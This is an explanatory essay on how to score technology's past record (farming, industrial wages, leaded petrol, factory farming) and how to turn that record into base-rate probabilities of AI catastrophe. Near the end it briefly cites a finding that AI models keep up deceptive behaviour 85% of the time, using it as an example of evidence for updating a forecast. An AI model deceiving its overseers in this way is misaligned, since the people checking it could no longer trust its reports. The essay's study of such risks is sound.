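Farming, the most important invention before 1800, may have made life worse for some people. The evidence comes from the height of skeletons, since children who are hungry or often ill tend to become shorter adults. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review in which 14 analyses, from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, found that people became shorter around the time they took up farming. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, the likely reasons are that early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, faced a greater risk of famine, and were exposed to more infections in permanent settlements.

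But height also depends on genes, and the farmers who spread across Europe had different ancestors from the hunter-gatherers already there. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two causes. For 167 prehistoric Europeans, they compared the height estimated from each person's bones with the height predicted from their DNA. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.82 cm shorter than the people who lived before farming.

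That figure is uncertain because only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming, and the genetic prediction accounted for just 8% of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for each person's overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, which could easily have arisen by chance.

A much larger study, *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023), suggests that the effect varied by region. It covers 3,507 skeletons from seven regions. In some regions, people had begun to shrink before they farmed. In the Levant and China, where people domesticated local species over a long period while still hunting and gathering, body size stayed fairly stable. In central and northern Europe, people grew taller at about the time when the ability to digest milk in adulthood evolved and became common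 there.

Where health did decline, recovery could be very slow. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 men and women from central and south-east Europe and describe a gradual recovery over 6,000 years. People could not easily have returned to hunting, because by then there were too many of them. Judgments of farming therefore depend on when they are made. In 4000 BCE a well-informed critic could have called farming a disaster for health, but today eight billion people depend on it.

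### Wages in the first factories

Industrial Britain escaped the Malthusian pattern, but its workers had to wait for much of the benefit. *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reproduces a summary by the historian Robert Allen. It shows that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. That is about 0.2% a year, which few people would notice in a working life.

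Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. He explains the pause by arguing that the new machines made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit doubled and owners took a larger share of national income. They then invested much of that profit in more machinery and buildings. After mid-century, wages began to rise in line with productivity.

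Other historians read the same period differently. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that what workers could buy grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed. Both can be true because workers did not consume the same goods they made. Suppose a weaver's wage rises by 10%, the price of cloth falls by 20%, and the price of bread rises by 10%. Measured in cloth, the employer now pays 37.5% more for the weaver's time, but a weaver who spends everything on bread can buy no more than before.

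Crafts concludes that modest productivity growth held wages back, and that economists who want a case of machines sharply reducing labour's share should look elsewhere. This makes early industrial Britain a weaker warning about automation than it first appears, although workers still had to live with slow wage growth.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue from such cases that new technology benefits most people only if it makes workers more useful, for example by creating new tasks for them, and if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. In their account, British wages rose later in the century partly because railways and engineering created new kinds of work, and partly because unions, factory laws and wider voting rights gave workers more power.

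One of their examples is the cotton gin, a machine for separating cotton fibres from seeds that was patented in the United States in 1794. It made cotton far more profitable, which encouraged planters to expand slavery, and the number of enslaved people in the country rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. The gin did what its inventor intended, and anyone who measured only cotton output would consider it a great success.

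The British case can be disputed. If Crafts is right that labour's share hardly changed, weak bargaining power was not the main reason wages grew slowly. Allen does find that labour's share fell, but his model explains the later recovery through investment, without unions or votes. Wages were also catching up by the 1850s, before most working men in the towns could vote (1867) and before unions gained full legal recognition (1871). Acemoglu and Johnson could answer that Parliament had already begun to limit factory hours in the 1830s and 1840s.

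A weaker version of their claim, that an invention helps people only if it reaches them, is hard to dispute. The WHO says that proven, cheap treatments could prevent most of today's deaths among young children, so these deaths have more to do with money, government and war than with a shortage of inventions.

### Four products that caused great harm

Some products killed huge numbers of people during the same two centuries. The table lists four of the best-known cases. The death tolls are rough estimates from United Nations agencies.

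| Product | First sold | Serious warning | Control | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1924–25, after refinery workers died | US ban for road vehicles in 1996; last country stopped in 2021 | Ending its use prevents about 1.2 million early deaths a year |
| Machine-made cigarettes | 1880s | 1950, when large studies linked smoking to lung cancer | Global treaty in force from 2005; still legal almost everywhere | About 100 million deaths in the 20th century |
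| Asbestos | 1870s | 1898, from British factory inspectors | British limits on dust in 1931 and full ban in 1999 | More than 200,000 deaths a year |
| CFCs (gases used in fridges and spray cans) | about 1930 | 1974, when chemists predicted damage to the ozone layer | Treaty in 1987; rich countries ended production by 1996 | Ozone over Antarctica should recover by about 2066 |

Leaded petrol had critics almost from the start. Oil companies added lead because it stopped engines from knocking, and in 1924 several workers who handled the additive went mad and died. At a government conference the following year, public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities. A committee then examined garage workers and drivers, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended further study. For decades the lead industry paid for most of that study. The harm was also hard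 to see, because a child who loses a few IQ points shows no obvious signs of poisoning.

Asbestos involves a different sort of delay, because some of the cancers it causes appear 30 or 40 years after a person breathes in the fibres. Deaths can therefore rise even after a country bans the material. By the time the harm is obvious, past exposure has already made much of the future harm unavoidable.

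CFCs are the most encouraging of these cases. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, predicted the problem from theory in 1974, and scientists in Antarctica reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985. Governments signed a treaty two years later. It helped that only a few companies made the gases and that they could develop substitutes. Even so, the ozone layer will not fully recover until well over a century after CFCs were first sold.

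These cases support part of what optimists believe. People eventually noticed each harm, identified its cause and acted, and none of the four products came close to ending civilisation. But the response often took longer than a human lifetime, and it depended on the harm being gradual enough to leave time to act.

Like any list of famous cases, this one cannot show how common such products are. All four also did some good. Asbestos prevented fires, and CFCs replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable.

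### From a trend to a count

In the United States, life expectancy rose by more than 22 years between 1900 and 1960, the same period in which cigarettes became popular. Someone who looked only at that trend would not have known that cigarettes were killing smokers. Because a trend combines the effects of everything that happened, it can't provide a base rate for technologies, which requires counting how many turned out well.

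A good overall return can include many failures and some serious harms. Suppose a country funds ten projects at $1 million each. Nine produce nothing and one produces $50 million of benefits. The average return is $5 per dollar, the same as the conservative estimate from Jones and Summers. Now suppose that one of the nine failures instead does $20 million of damage and the successful project produces $70 million of benefits. The average return is still $5 per dollar.

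Near misses do not affect trends either. If a false alarm almost starts a nuclear war, life expectancy that year is the same as it would have been without the alarm.

Even a careful count would depend on what counts as one technology. According to Jones and Summers, there were 2.47 million applications for Android phones in 2019. If each one is a technology, and most do no harm, then technology has an almost perfect record. But the smartphone could also be counted as a single case, and people still disagree about how it has turned out.

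Technologies also depend on one another. The washing machine, the lift and the computer all needed electricity, and all benefited from the same engineers, courts and newspapers that helped people find and fix faults. Their good results are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. By a standard formula, *n* cases with an average correlation of *c* carry as much information about the average outcome as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 technologies would provide as much information as about nine independent ones.

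Harmful products can be related too. The chemist Thomas Midgley developed both leaded petrol and CFCs while working for General Motors. Each time, he was looking for a cheap chemical to solve an immediate technical problem, and the main danger was to people far from the product. Counting these as two unrelated failures would overstate the evidence, just as it would to count the washing machine and the lift as two unrelated successes.

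Judgments of how past technologies turned out depend most on the choice of reference class, because nearly all of the improvement in living standards happened in one episode that began around 1800. Most inventions since then accompanied rising prosperity, but the typical person in the world became much richer in about two of the twenty centuries since the year 1. Neither inventions since 1800 nor centuries since the year 1 are obviously the wrong reference class.

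Optimists can reply that the same thing has happened in many countries. Japan, South Korea and China industrialised at different times and under different governments, and living standards rose enormously in all three. This is evidence that the gains did not depend on anything peculiar to Britain. It is weaker evidence about new technologies, because the later countries mostly adopted inventions that others had already tested and could sometimes skip the ones that had gone badly.

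### Attempts to keep score

The obvious remedy would be to draw a random sample of technologies, including forgotten ones, and judge what each did to human welfare. Research on harmful innovation is still some way from this. Biggi and Giuliani (2021), in *The noxious consequences of innovation*, reviewed the field and called it relatively recent. They used the references in academic papers to see which works researchers cite together, and found five groups of studies:

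- the effects on workers who have to accept new technology
- changes to industries and economies that are not environmentally sustainable
- the downsides of innovation and growth
- the dangers of emerging technologies
- the risks when firms share ideas with outsiders

The review covers what academics have written about. Many papers on a danger might mean that it did a lot of harm, or just that the subject was fashionable, so the review cannot show what share of inventions did damage.

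Researchers have come closest to systematic scoring in chemistry, because computers can estimate how poisonous a molecule is from its structure. Biggi's doctoral thesis, *Toxic Inventions* (2021), used such methods to assess the hazards of chemicals that industrial laboratories invent. Biggi, Giuliani and Martinelli (2021), in *Living in a poisonous World*, studied pesticide patents, expecting the invention of very toxic products to move from rich democracies to poorer authoritarian countries. Pesticide patents did boom in China after 2005, but California remained a leader in inventing the most toxic pesticides.

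Using patents avoids one serious bias, since inventors file them before anybody knows whether a product will succeed. But a toxicity score measures only hazard, not actual harm or benefit. A highly poisonous pesticide that farmers never used did no harm, and one that they used carefully might have saved a harvest. CFCs would easily have passed such a test because they are barely toxic to people, but they damaged the upper atmosphere, an effect nobody had thought to check for.

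### Judging one technology at a time

Even without a count, the record clearly shows that people since 1800 have been better off with technological progress as a whole than they would have been without it, at least by the measures in the first table. Anyone who proposed to stop all invention would have to explain why the next two centuries would be so different from the last two. The record also gives some reason to expect that a useful new technology will bring ordinary benefits, and that people will eventually control harms that are slow and visible.

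But governments and companies rarely choose between all technology and none. In 1925 American officials had to decide about lead in petrol, and the excellent average return on innovation didn't help them decide. Engineers already knew that alcohol could also stop engines from knocking, although it cost more, so the country could have banned lead without giving up cars.

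## Which value judgments does scoring the record require?

Nearly everyone now agrees that putting lead in petrol was a mistake. People who reach that verdict count the health of children whose families never owned a car, and give it more weight than what drivers saved. They also judge the effects over decades, long enough for the harm to appear, and compare leaded petrol with petrol containing alcohol, not with a world without cars. Few would dispute these choices for lead, but for other technologies, changing one of them can change the verdict from success to failure.

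### Average or total welfare

Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico. Over the same period Mexico's population tripled, while Japan's grew by only 30%. Japan made more progress if progress means a higher average standard of living. If it means more welfare in total, the additional Mexicans count too, and Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, work out by how much. They define total welfare as the number of people multiplied by the welfare of each, which leads to this formula:

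welfare growth = (*v* × population growth) + growth in consumption per person

Here *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a person's annual consumption. The estimate for the United States in 2006 starts from the $7.4 million at which the Environmental Protection Agency values preventing one death. Dividing that by the 40 years a middle-aged American could still expect to live gives $185,000 a year, or about 4.9 times the average consumption of $38,000. For the world since 1960, *v* averages 2.7, so one percentage point of population growth counts the same as 2.7 points of consumption growth.

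Across 101 countries, consumption per person grows by an average of 2.1% a year and total welfare by 6.2%. When countries are ranked by growth in total welfare instead of consumption per person, Mexico rises from the 36th percentile to the 88th, and Japan falls to the 32nd.

No further data could show which ranking is right. Adhami and colleagues take no side, and they mention well-known objections to both views. Someone who cares only about the total should prefer an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller, thriving one. If only the average matters, the disappearance of people whose lives are good but below average should be welcome. The calculation also treats a year of a new person's life as worth the same as an extra year for somebody already alive, which is another value judgment.

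The choice matters even more for the long period before 1800, when better farming mostly produced more people at about the same standard of living. Thousands of years of invention achieved very little on the average view but were a great success on the total view, as long as the extra people had lives worth living.

### Losers, deadlines and alternatives

Suppose a new poultry plant saves a million shoppers £20 a year each and costs 1,000 small farmers £5,000 a year each. The gains come to £20 million and the losses to £5 million, so an economist will report a net benefit of £15 million a year. The shoppers could compensate the farmers in full and still gain, but usually nobody arranges this. If the farmers were already poor, someone who gives priority to the poorest might call the plant a failure without disputing any of the economist's figures.

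The verdict also depends on when it is made. If a chicken plant sells cheap meat for 30 years and then starts a deadly flu epidemic, it looks like a success in year 29 and a disaster in year 31. Waiting gives a fuller account, but a verdict reached after a century comes too late to help the people who must decide whether to build the next plant.

Judging the record also requires an alternative history to compare it with. Danaher points out that there are many possible worlds to compare with ours, some much better and some much worse, so the same person can look like an optimist or a pessimist depending on the comparison.

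A dispute about livestock and new diseases depends on this choice. *Understanding the roles of economy and society in the relative risks* (Hinchliffe, Blanchette and colleagues, 2024) replies to a study that compared intensive and extensive farms producing the same amount of meat. Intensive farming looks safer on that comparison, partly because it needs less land, which reduces contact between livestock and wild animals. For example, the expected growth in Brazilian beef production between 2000 and 2040 would require about 140,000 square kilometres of extra pasture at current yields, but 570,000 if farmers switched entirely to less intensive methods.

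Hinchliffe and colleagues object that intensive producers help create the demand they meet, so a world with intensive farms contains more animals. Compared with a world with less meat, intensive farms may have no safety advantage. Researchers can investigate what people would probably have eaten without intensive farms, but they cannot use data to decide whether to compare those farms with the most likely alternative or the best one available.

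### Industrial animal farming, scored three ways

Industrial animal farming combines selective breeding, manufactured feed, vaccines and large sheds, and it has produced the plentiful, cheap meat, eggs and milk its developers wanted. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), people slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimates that people also slaughtered about 130 billion farmed fish in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. Anthis and Anthis (2019), in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, estimate that 74% of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish are on industrial farms, but warn that these figures are very uncertain.

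Industrial farming has mostly been a success if judged by human nutrition and cost. The inflation-adjusted price of chicken in the United States fell from $2.22 a pound in 1980 to $1.74 in 2004. *Chicken Consumption Continues Longrun Rise* (Buzby and Wells, 2006) attributes part of that drop to breeding and mass production.

Cheaper animal products matter most in poor countries. More than half of the world's preschool children lack enough iron, vitamin A or zinc, according to UN Geneva's *FAO makes case for meat, eggs and milk* (2023), which summarizes a report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Animal products are rich in nutrients that are hard to get enough of from plants. But Headey and Alderman found in *The Relative Caloric Prices of Healthy and Unhealthy Foods Differ Systematically* (2019) that eggs and fresh milk in poorer countries often cost ten times as much per calorie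 as staples such as rice or maize. Where large commercial farms took over, as in India, egg and poultry prices fell markedly.

The effect on children's health is harder to establish. Headey and Alderman found more stunting (being very short for one's age) in countries where milk was more expensive, but comparing national averages cannot show that the price was the cause. *Dietary Strategies for Complementary Feeding between 6 and 24 Months of Age* reports two pooled analyses, each of only two studies. In one, babies who ate more egg had a 30% lower risk of stunting, but in the other, an egg a day had no effect on height. Much of the extra meat has also gone to people who were probably not short of nutrients. The average person eats 136 kg a year in Hong Kong and 3 kg in Burundi. Even small amounts of processed red meat can raise the risk of heart disease and bowel cancer.

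Counting the animals' own welfare can reverse the verdict. In *Economic standing of animals*, Leitzel and Shaikh observe that cost-benefit analyses of farm policy give animals no standing, so their suffering matters only as far as people mind it. Suppose instead that it counts directly, and that cheap animal products make the average person's life 1% better. Across eight billion people, that benefit equals 80 million good years of human life every year. Anthis and Anthis estimated that 31 billion farmed land animals were alive at any given time. If 74% of them, about 23 billion, live on industrial farms, the harm exceeds the benefit when a year there is more than 0.35% as bad for an animal as a good year is good for a person. Adding farmed fish, of which they estimated between 39 and 216 billion, lowers that threshold to between 0.13% and 0.03%.

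On those assumptions, very little suffering per animal is enough to make industrial farming a failure. But the animals' lives may not be bad on balance. *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?* argues that fairly small changes to guesses about the intensity of pain could turn the estimated value of their lives positive. It is still hard to believe that life is worth living for the birds described in IEEE Spectrum's *How Chicken Beat Beef in America*, which live for less than seven weeks, with malformed bodies, in dim light. If their lives are positive, however, then on the total view every additional chicken is a benefit, and industrial farming is an even greater success than it appears from the nutrition figures.

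The score also depends on how much weight animals are given. *Weighing Animal Worth* considers an estimate in which livestock suffering outweighs humanity's gains and the world is getting worse, and replies that giving animals a third of the weight would make the trend roughly flat. How much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's is at least partly a value judgment, though what the chicken feels is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it precisely.

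Industrial farming has a mixed record if it is scored by its effects on the worst-off people within a generation. Malnourished children gain if eggs become cheap enough for their parents to buy, but small farmers can lose their livelihoods. *Determining the influence of livelihoods, land access, and location on household food* found less varied diets in households that kept poultry in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. It also describes a national poultry industry in which policy barriers keep smallholders out of the market. The poultry-keeping households may have been poorer to begin with, so the finding does not prove that large farms harmed them.

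Hinchliffe and colleagues provide stronger evidence of harm, reporting that cattle feedlots in South America expanded partly by dispossessing indigenous groups. Producers elsewhere have settled in deprived rural areas where migrant labour is plentiful and governments have relaxed labour laws to attract them. The verdict therefore depends on whether the worst-off people in each place buy eggs or sell them.

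Some judgments are the same on all three scorings. A cheap egg for a malnourished child is always a benefit, though other effects may outweigh it. A pandemic that began on a farm would always be a harm, since it would disrupt food supplies, kill many people and probably hit the poorest hardest.

### Are optimists measuring the right things?

Some critics accept the optimists' figures but deny that what they measure is good. Danaher calls this the values critique. For example, an optimist may welcome higher incomes and a wider choice of products, while a critic thinks a life of simple pleasures is better. Critics raise similar doubts about future technology. If it let people live for centuries, they might become bored or reckless, and if only some people could have longer lives, society might split into two tiers.

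Danaher replies with a strategy he calls "pluralistic overwhelm". The optimist picks many values, such as health, wealth, education and equality, and argues that life has improved on every one. The critic must then either admit that the good is prevailing over the bad or deny that anything has value.

This argument works well against someone who merely prefers health to wealth, because both have increased. But critics have more options than Danaher allows. The optimist drew up the list, so a critic can add something that got worse, such as the number of animals in confinement. A critic can also agree that nine of ten things improved but hold that the tenth matters more than the other nine together.

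According to the treadmill critique, life has improved but expectations rise just as fast. The idea goes back to the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought that people who satisfy one desire move on to the next. Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, applies it to technology. He argues that whole societies, like individuals, can get used to better circumstances, so drugs and robots will not make people radically happier.

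Danaher replies that many goods do not depend on what people are used to. Someone who lives to 150 is better off than someone who dies at 70, even if each extra year adds a little less, and Agar concedes that the treadmill may apply only to subjective satisfaction and well-being. Danaher also mentions David Pearce, an optimist who thinks technology could raise the level of happiness to which people return, but this is a prediction and cannot help score the past. The point about longer lives is much stronger, because even someone who cares only about how happy people feel should agree that a child who dies at two loses decades of happiness, whatever level that happiness would have settled at.

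### Survival, hunger and pain

An optimist's best answer is to drop the long list and rely on a few goods that almost every ethical view recognises: the survival of children, freedom from hunger and the relief of pain. A monk who believes that wealth corrupts can still be glad that far fewer young children die now than in 1800. Nearly everyone would count vaccines and anaesthetics as successes by this standard.

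This argument is hard to fault as a defence of the human record since 1800, and neither the values critique nor the treadmill critique weakens it much. But most inventions have little to do with survival, hunger or severe pain, so the argument does not help to decide whether television or the smartphone turned out well. It also does not settle what to do when the goods conflict, as when a factory feeds a city but poisons its workers.

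If pain is bad because of how it feels, a chicken's pain is bad too, provided that chickens feel it. Anyone who credits technology for the pain that anaesthetics prevent should then also count the pain of animals on industrial farms against it. An optimist can answer that human pain matters more, but needs to argue for how much more.

### Agreement about extinction

Human extinction is a disaster by all of these standards of human welfare. Every living child would die, total human welfare would fall to zero, and the worst-off would die with everyone else. *What is Techno-Optimism?* (Königs 2022) classes anyone who sees a 20% chance of extinction as a pessimist, whatever that person thinks about average welfare or the welfare of chickens.

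Disputes about scoring therefore affect the claim that technology has been good much more than the probability of catastrophe. Two people who disagree about whether animals count, and so about industrial farming, can look at the same evidence about AI and reach the same estimate of the chance that it will kill everyone. The disputes do matter if an optimist uses the share of technologies that "turned out well" as a prior for AI, but the optimist could avoid most of this problem by counting how often technologies caused disasters of a stated size.

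Values also affect how much worse we judge extinction to be than a smaller disaster. On the total view, the deaths of all eight billion people could be far worse than the deaths of seven billion, because all future people would be lost too. On the average view, it is unclear what value to give a world with no people.

A few people would not regard human extinction as bad overall. Someone could conclude that the world would be better without humans if they think farmed animals suffer terribly, that this suffering matters a great deal, and that people will never stop farming them. Someone who believes no amount of happiness makes up for suffering could reach the same conclusion. Either might still oppose killing anyone, for instance because it would violate people's rights.

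Others would welcome AI successors. Danaher deliberately allows for kinds of technological optimism in which humanity's descendants are not human. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), imagined intelligent machines inheriting the world from people much as children do from their parents. For someone who shares this hope, the end of the human species need not be a catastrophe if the machines live well. That depends partly on the factual question of whether the machines can feel, because machines that feel nothing may have no welfare. Someone with this hope could expect machines to replace humanity this century and still give a low p(doom).

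## How does the record become a probability of AI catastrophe?

Counting only extinctions avoids most disputes over whether a technology turned out well. It also makes the base rate hard to estimate, because no invention has wiped out humanity. If ten past inventions looked capable of causing extinction and none did, the observed rate is zero out of ten.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that the base rate for human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero". Taken literally, this would make evidence useless, since a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever people later observe. The same reasoning at the start of 1945 would have given nuclear weapons no chance of destroying a city, because they had never done so. The essay grants that the past is a limited guide, so a more charitable reading is that estimates should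 start very low, which leaves open how low.

### Estimating a rate from zero cases

The classic solution comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, an 18th-century French mathematician who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if it has risen every day so far. His rule amounts to adding two imaginary cases to the record, one of each outcome. Someone who has seen *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions adds one imaginary extinction and one imaginary safe invention. The chance that the next threatening invention causes extinction is then:

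1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

The imaginary cases represent the starting assumption that every rate of extinction from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The record then makes some rates less credible than others. Ten safe inventions in a row would have a 1-in-1,024 chance of happening if half of all threatening inventions caused extinction, but about a 90% chance if 1% of them did. Ten safe inventions therefore almost rule out a rate of 50% but are very weak evidence against a rate of 1%. Laplace's formula averages all the possible rates, weighting each by how credible it is after this adjustment.

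In 1946 the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended a different starting assumption, known as a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. It gives more weight to rates close to 0% or 100% and less to those in the middle. This is equivalent to adding half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary safe invention, so the chance is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1), or:

1 ÷ (2*n* + 2)

| Threatening inventions, with no extinctions | Laplace | Jeffreys |
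|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 90 | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Statisticians use both the Laplace and Jeffreys priors when they have no other information, but with any reasonable number of cases the Jeffreys estimate is about half the Laplace estimate. In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) ask why two ways of expressing ignorance should give different answers from the same data. They developed a method that needs no prior, but its estimates generally fall between the other two. For ten inventions, the choice of method therefore still matters less than the choice of inventions.

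Laplace knew that his rule left out knowledge of causes. Taking history to be 5,000 years long, he put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1, but he added that they would be incomparably greater for someone who understood why the sun rises. Similarly, the steam engine had no way of killing everyone, and knowing that is more useful than adding one more safe invention to a tally. The formulas also assume that every case carries the same chance of disaster. If inventions are becoming more powerful, the early ones are weaker evidence about the next.

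### A count of threatening inventions

In 2023 Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys formula to real inventions. From Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, he picked those for which he could construct a story about how they might cause something like extinction. He counted them first by invention and then by broad category. For a third count, he used the share of today's emerging technologies that come with plausible claims of extinction risk to estimate how many past technologies he would have found threatening. The case numbers in the table follow from his formula and his published estimates.

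| What counts as a case | Approximate number of cases | Chance of extinction within 50 years | 99th-percentile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category of threatening inventions | 9 | 5.0% | 40.1% |
| A single threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| A past technology, judged by today's share | 7 | 6.3% | 48.7% |

The last column gives the rate at which a record without extinctions would have a 1% chance of occurring. For nine categories this is about 40%, because nine things that each have a 60% chance of being safe will all be safe about 1% of the time. A record of nine categories is too short to rule out a risk of 20%, because at that rate all nine would still be safe about 13% of the time. The 40% figure does not mean that the true rate has a 1% chance of being higher, since calculating that chance would require a prior.

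Freitas-Groff expects the estimates to be too high for a forecast based on reference classes and suggests treating them as upper bounds, because the calculation starts from a 50% chance of extinction and ignores everything else we know, including humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. He is even more confident that the 99th-percentile figures are upper bounds. These are good reasons to start lower, but they do not limit the estimate someone can reach after adding evidence about AI. He encourages readers to make such adjustments, and he gives this class far less weight than two others, known extinction threats and the arrival of more intelligent species.

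Freitas-Groff's ten-year estimates run from 0.5% to 5.9%, almost the same as the 50-year ones. This is odd, because the risk from a real hazard should usually grow when people are exposed to it for five times as long. The estimates are close because the formula counts inventions rather than years. The small difference presumably arises because some recent inventions have been around for ten years but not yet for fifty.

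### Choosing the prior and the count

Because no extinctions have been observed, the estimate is the number of imaginary extinctions divided by the total number of cases, real and imaginary. The analyst chooses the number of imaginary extinctions before looking at any history.

Suppose an optimist starts from a belief equivalent to having seen 1,000 threatening inventions and one extinction. Ten real inventions without an extinction lower the estimated risk from 0.1% to 0.099%, and 90 lower it to 0.092%. The low estimate comes almost entirely from the starting belief, though the optimist might sincerely describe it as a lesson from history. A pessimist who starts from a belief equivalent to nine extinctions in ten cases would still estimate the risk at 45% after ten safe inventions, and at 9% after 90.

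The choice of prior matters much less for outcomes that have happened. Freitas-Groff noted this when he also estimated the chance that an invention transforms the world as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. If five out of 30 inventions had such an effect, Laplace's rule would give 18.8% and Jeffreys's 17.7%. If none did, the rules would give 3.1% and 1.6%.

Optimism or pessimism can enter just as easily through the choice of which inventions to count. Someone who includes every invention, even the teaspoon, might reach 10,000 cases and a Jeffreys estimate of 0.005%. The estimate rises to 17% if only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are accepted as comparable, because that leaves two cases. The teaspoon clearly does not belong, since nobody could reasonably have feared that it would end the world, but most inventions are harder to classify. If analysts include any invention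 they can imagine causing a catastrophe, then those who imagine more disasters will, oddly, count more safe cases and calculate a lower risk from AI.

Related inventions should count for less. By the earlier formula for correlated cases, 81 inventions with an average correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as nine independent ones. This adjustment alone could raise the Jeffreys estimate from 0.6% to 5%. Also, only survivors can consult the record, so they would find no extinctions in it however dangerous the inventions had been.

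Recent work has not produced a firmer figure from past inventions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) maintains that no historical precedents or even close analogies exist for inferring the probability. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports an estimate that natural hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes, have less than a 1-in-870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. That estimate does not cover AI, and ÓhÉigeartaigh stresses how uncertain any figure for an unprecedented threat must be.

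No disaster has killed everyone, so one way to estimate the chance of one is to count smaller disasters. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses lists of wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters, and finds 11 since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. The chance of a disaster that kills 10% is about 0.2% a year, so a disaster ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common. Extending that pattern to the death of everyone would give 0.02% a year, or about 1% over 50 years.

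That last step goes well beyond the data. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that scientists can do something similar with asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how often larger ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable model that connects famines to extinction, let alone to an AI catastrophe. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* does not attempt this step. It argues that the mere presence of technology cannot raise the risk far above the historical rate, since no technology has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind, and that people should look for features that a new technology shares with past causes of catastrophe. For example, AI can copy itself, as a pathogen does.

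### Updating on evidence about AI

A forecaster can take evidence of this kind into account with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The calculation is easiest in odds. A 4.5% probability of extinction is odds of 1 to 21, or one chance of extinction for every 21 of survival. The forecaster multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio and converts the result back to a probability.

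*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mentions evidence that AI models maintain deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a finding had a 50% chance of turning up if AI will cause extinction and a 5% chance if it will not. The likelihood ratio is then 50 ÷ 5 = 10.

| Starting probability | Starting odds | Odds after multiplying by 10 | New probability |
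|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (90 cases) | 1 to 199 | 10 to 199 | about 5% |
| 4.5% (10 cases) | 1 to 21 | 10 to 21 | about 32% |

Two people who agree about the new evidence can therefore end up at 5% and 32% only because one counted 90 inventions and the other counted ten. Reassuring evidence works the same way but has a ratio below one. A ratio of one tenth would lower the second person's estimate from 4.5% to about 0.5%.

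People can also disagree about the ratio. An optimist might argue that researchers who look for deception will find some whether or not AI is dangerous, and put the chance of finding it at 50% if AI is dangerous and 40% if it is not. The ratio is then only 1.25, and an estimate of 4.5% rises to 5.6%. Nobody can rerun history to measure the ratio, so it is partly a judgment, and someone who already expects things to go well may choose a low one without noticing. Considering the opposite result helps to check that judgment. The forecaster who chose 50% and 5% has to accept that *not* finding deception would have roughly halved the odds of extinction. A critic who would have dismissed that result should not treat the finding of deception as strong evidence.

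For some questions, the historical record has a likelihood ratio of exactly one. One hypothesis is that no invention causes extinction. A rival hypothesis is that none does until people build one they cannot control. Both fit the past perfectly. Martin and colleagues describe the same problem with an example adapted from Popper. One theory holds that all swans are white, and another holds that they are all black except in Raleigh, where they are white. Someone who looks only in Raleigh cannot learn which theory is better, however many white swans they count.

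A longer list of safe inventions is not enough to answer someone who thinks AI is different in a way that matters. But optimists can fairly reply that anyone can make up such a difference for any new technology. A critic who claims one has to give independent reasons for believing it.

### Using the same evidence twice

Multiplying by a likelihood ratio is legitimate only if the evidence has not already affected the prior. For example, a critic might think AI is unusually dangerous because it can act on its own. The critic could keep only nine of the 81 inventions, discarding the rest as too passive to compare with AI, which gives a 5% probability of catastrophe. Or the critic could keep all 81, start at 0.6%, and multiply the odds by 10 because AI can act on its own, which gives about 6%. Either would be reasonable, but doing both would count the same evidence twice and give 34%.

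An optimist can make the same mistake in reverse. Suppose that people have usually noticed dangerous technologies in time to control them. That is one reason the record contains no extinctions, so the estimate of 0.6% already partly reflects it. If the optimist then divides the odds by 10 because people are good at controlling technology, the estimate falls to 0.06% with no new information. Evidence about controlling AI in particular, such as a new method for detecting deception, would justify lowering the odds.

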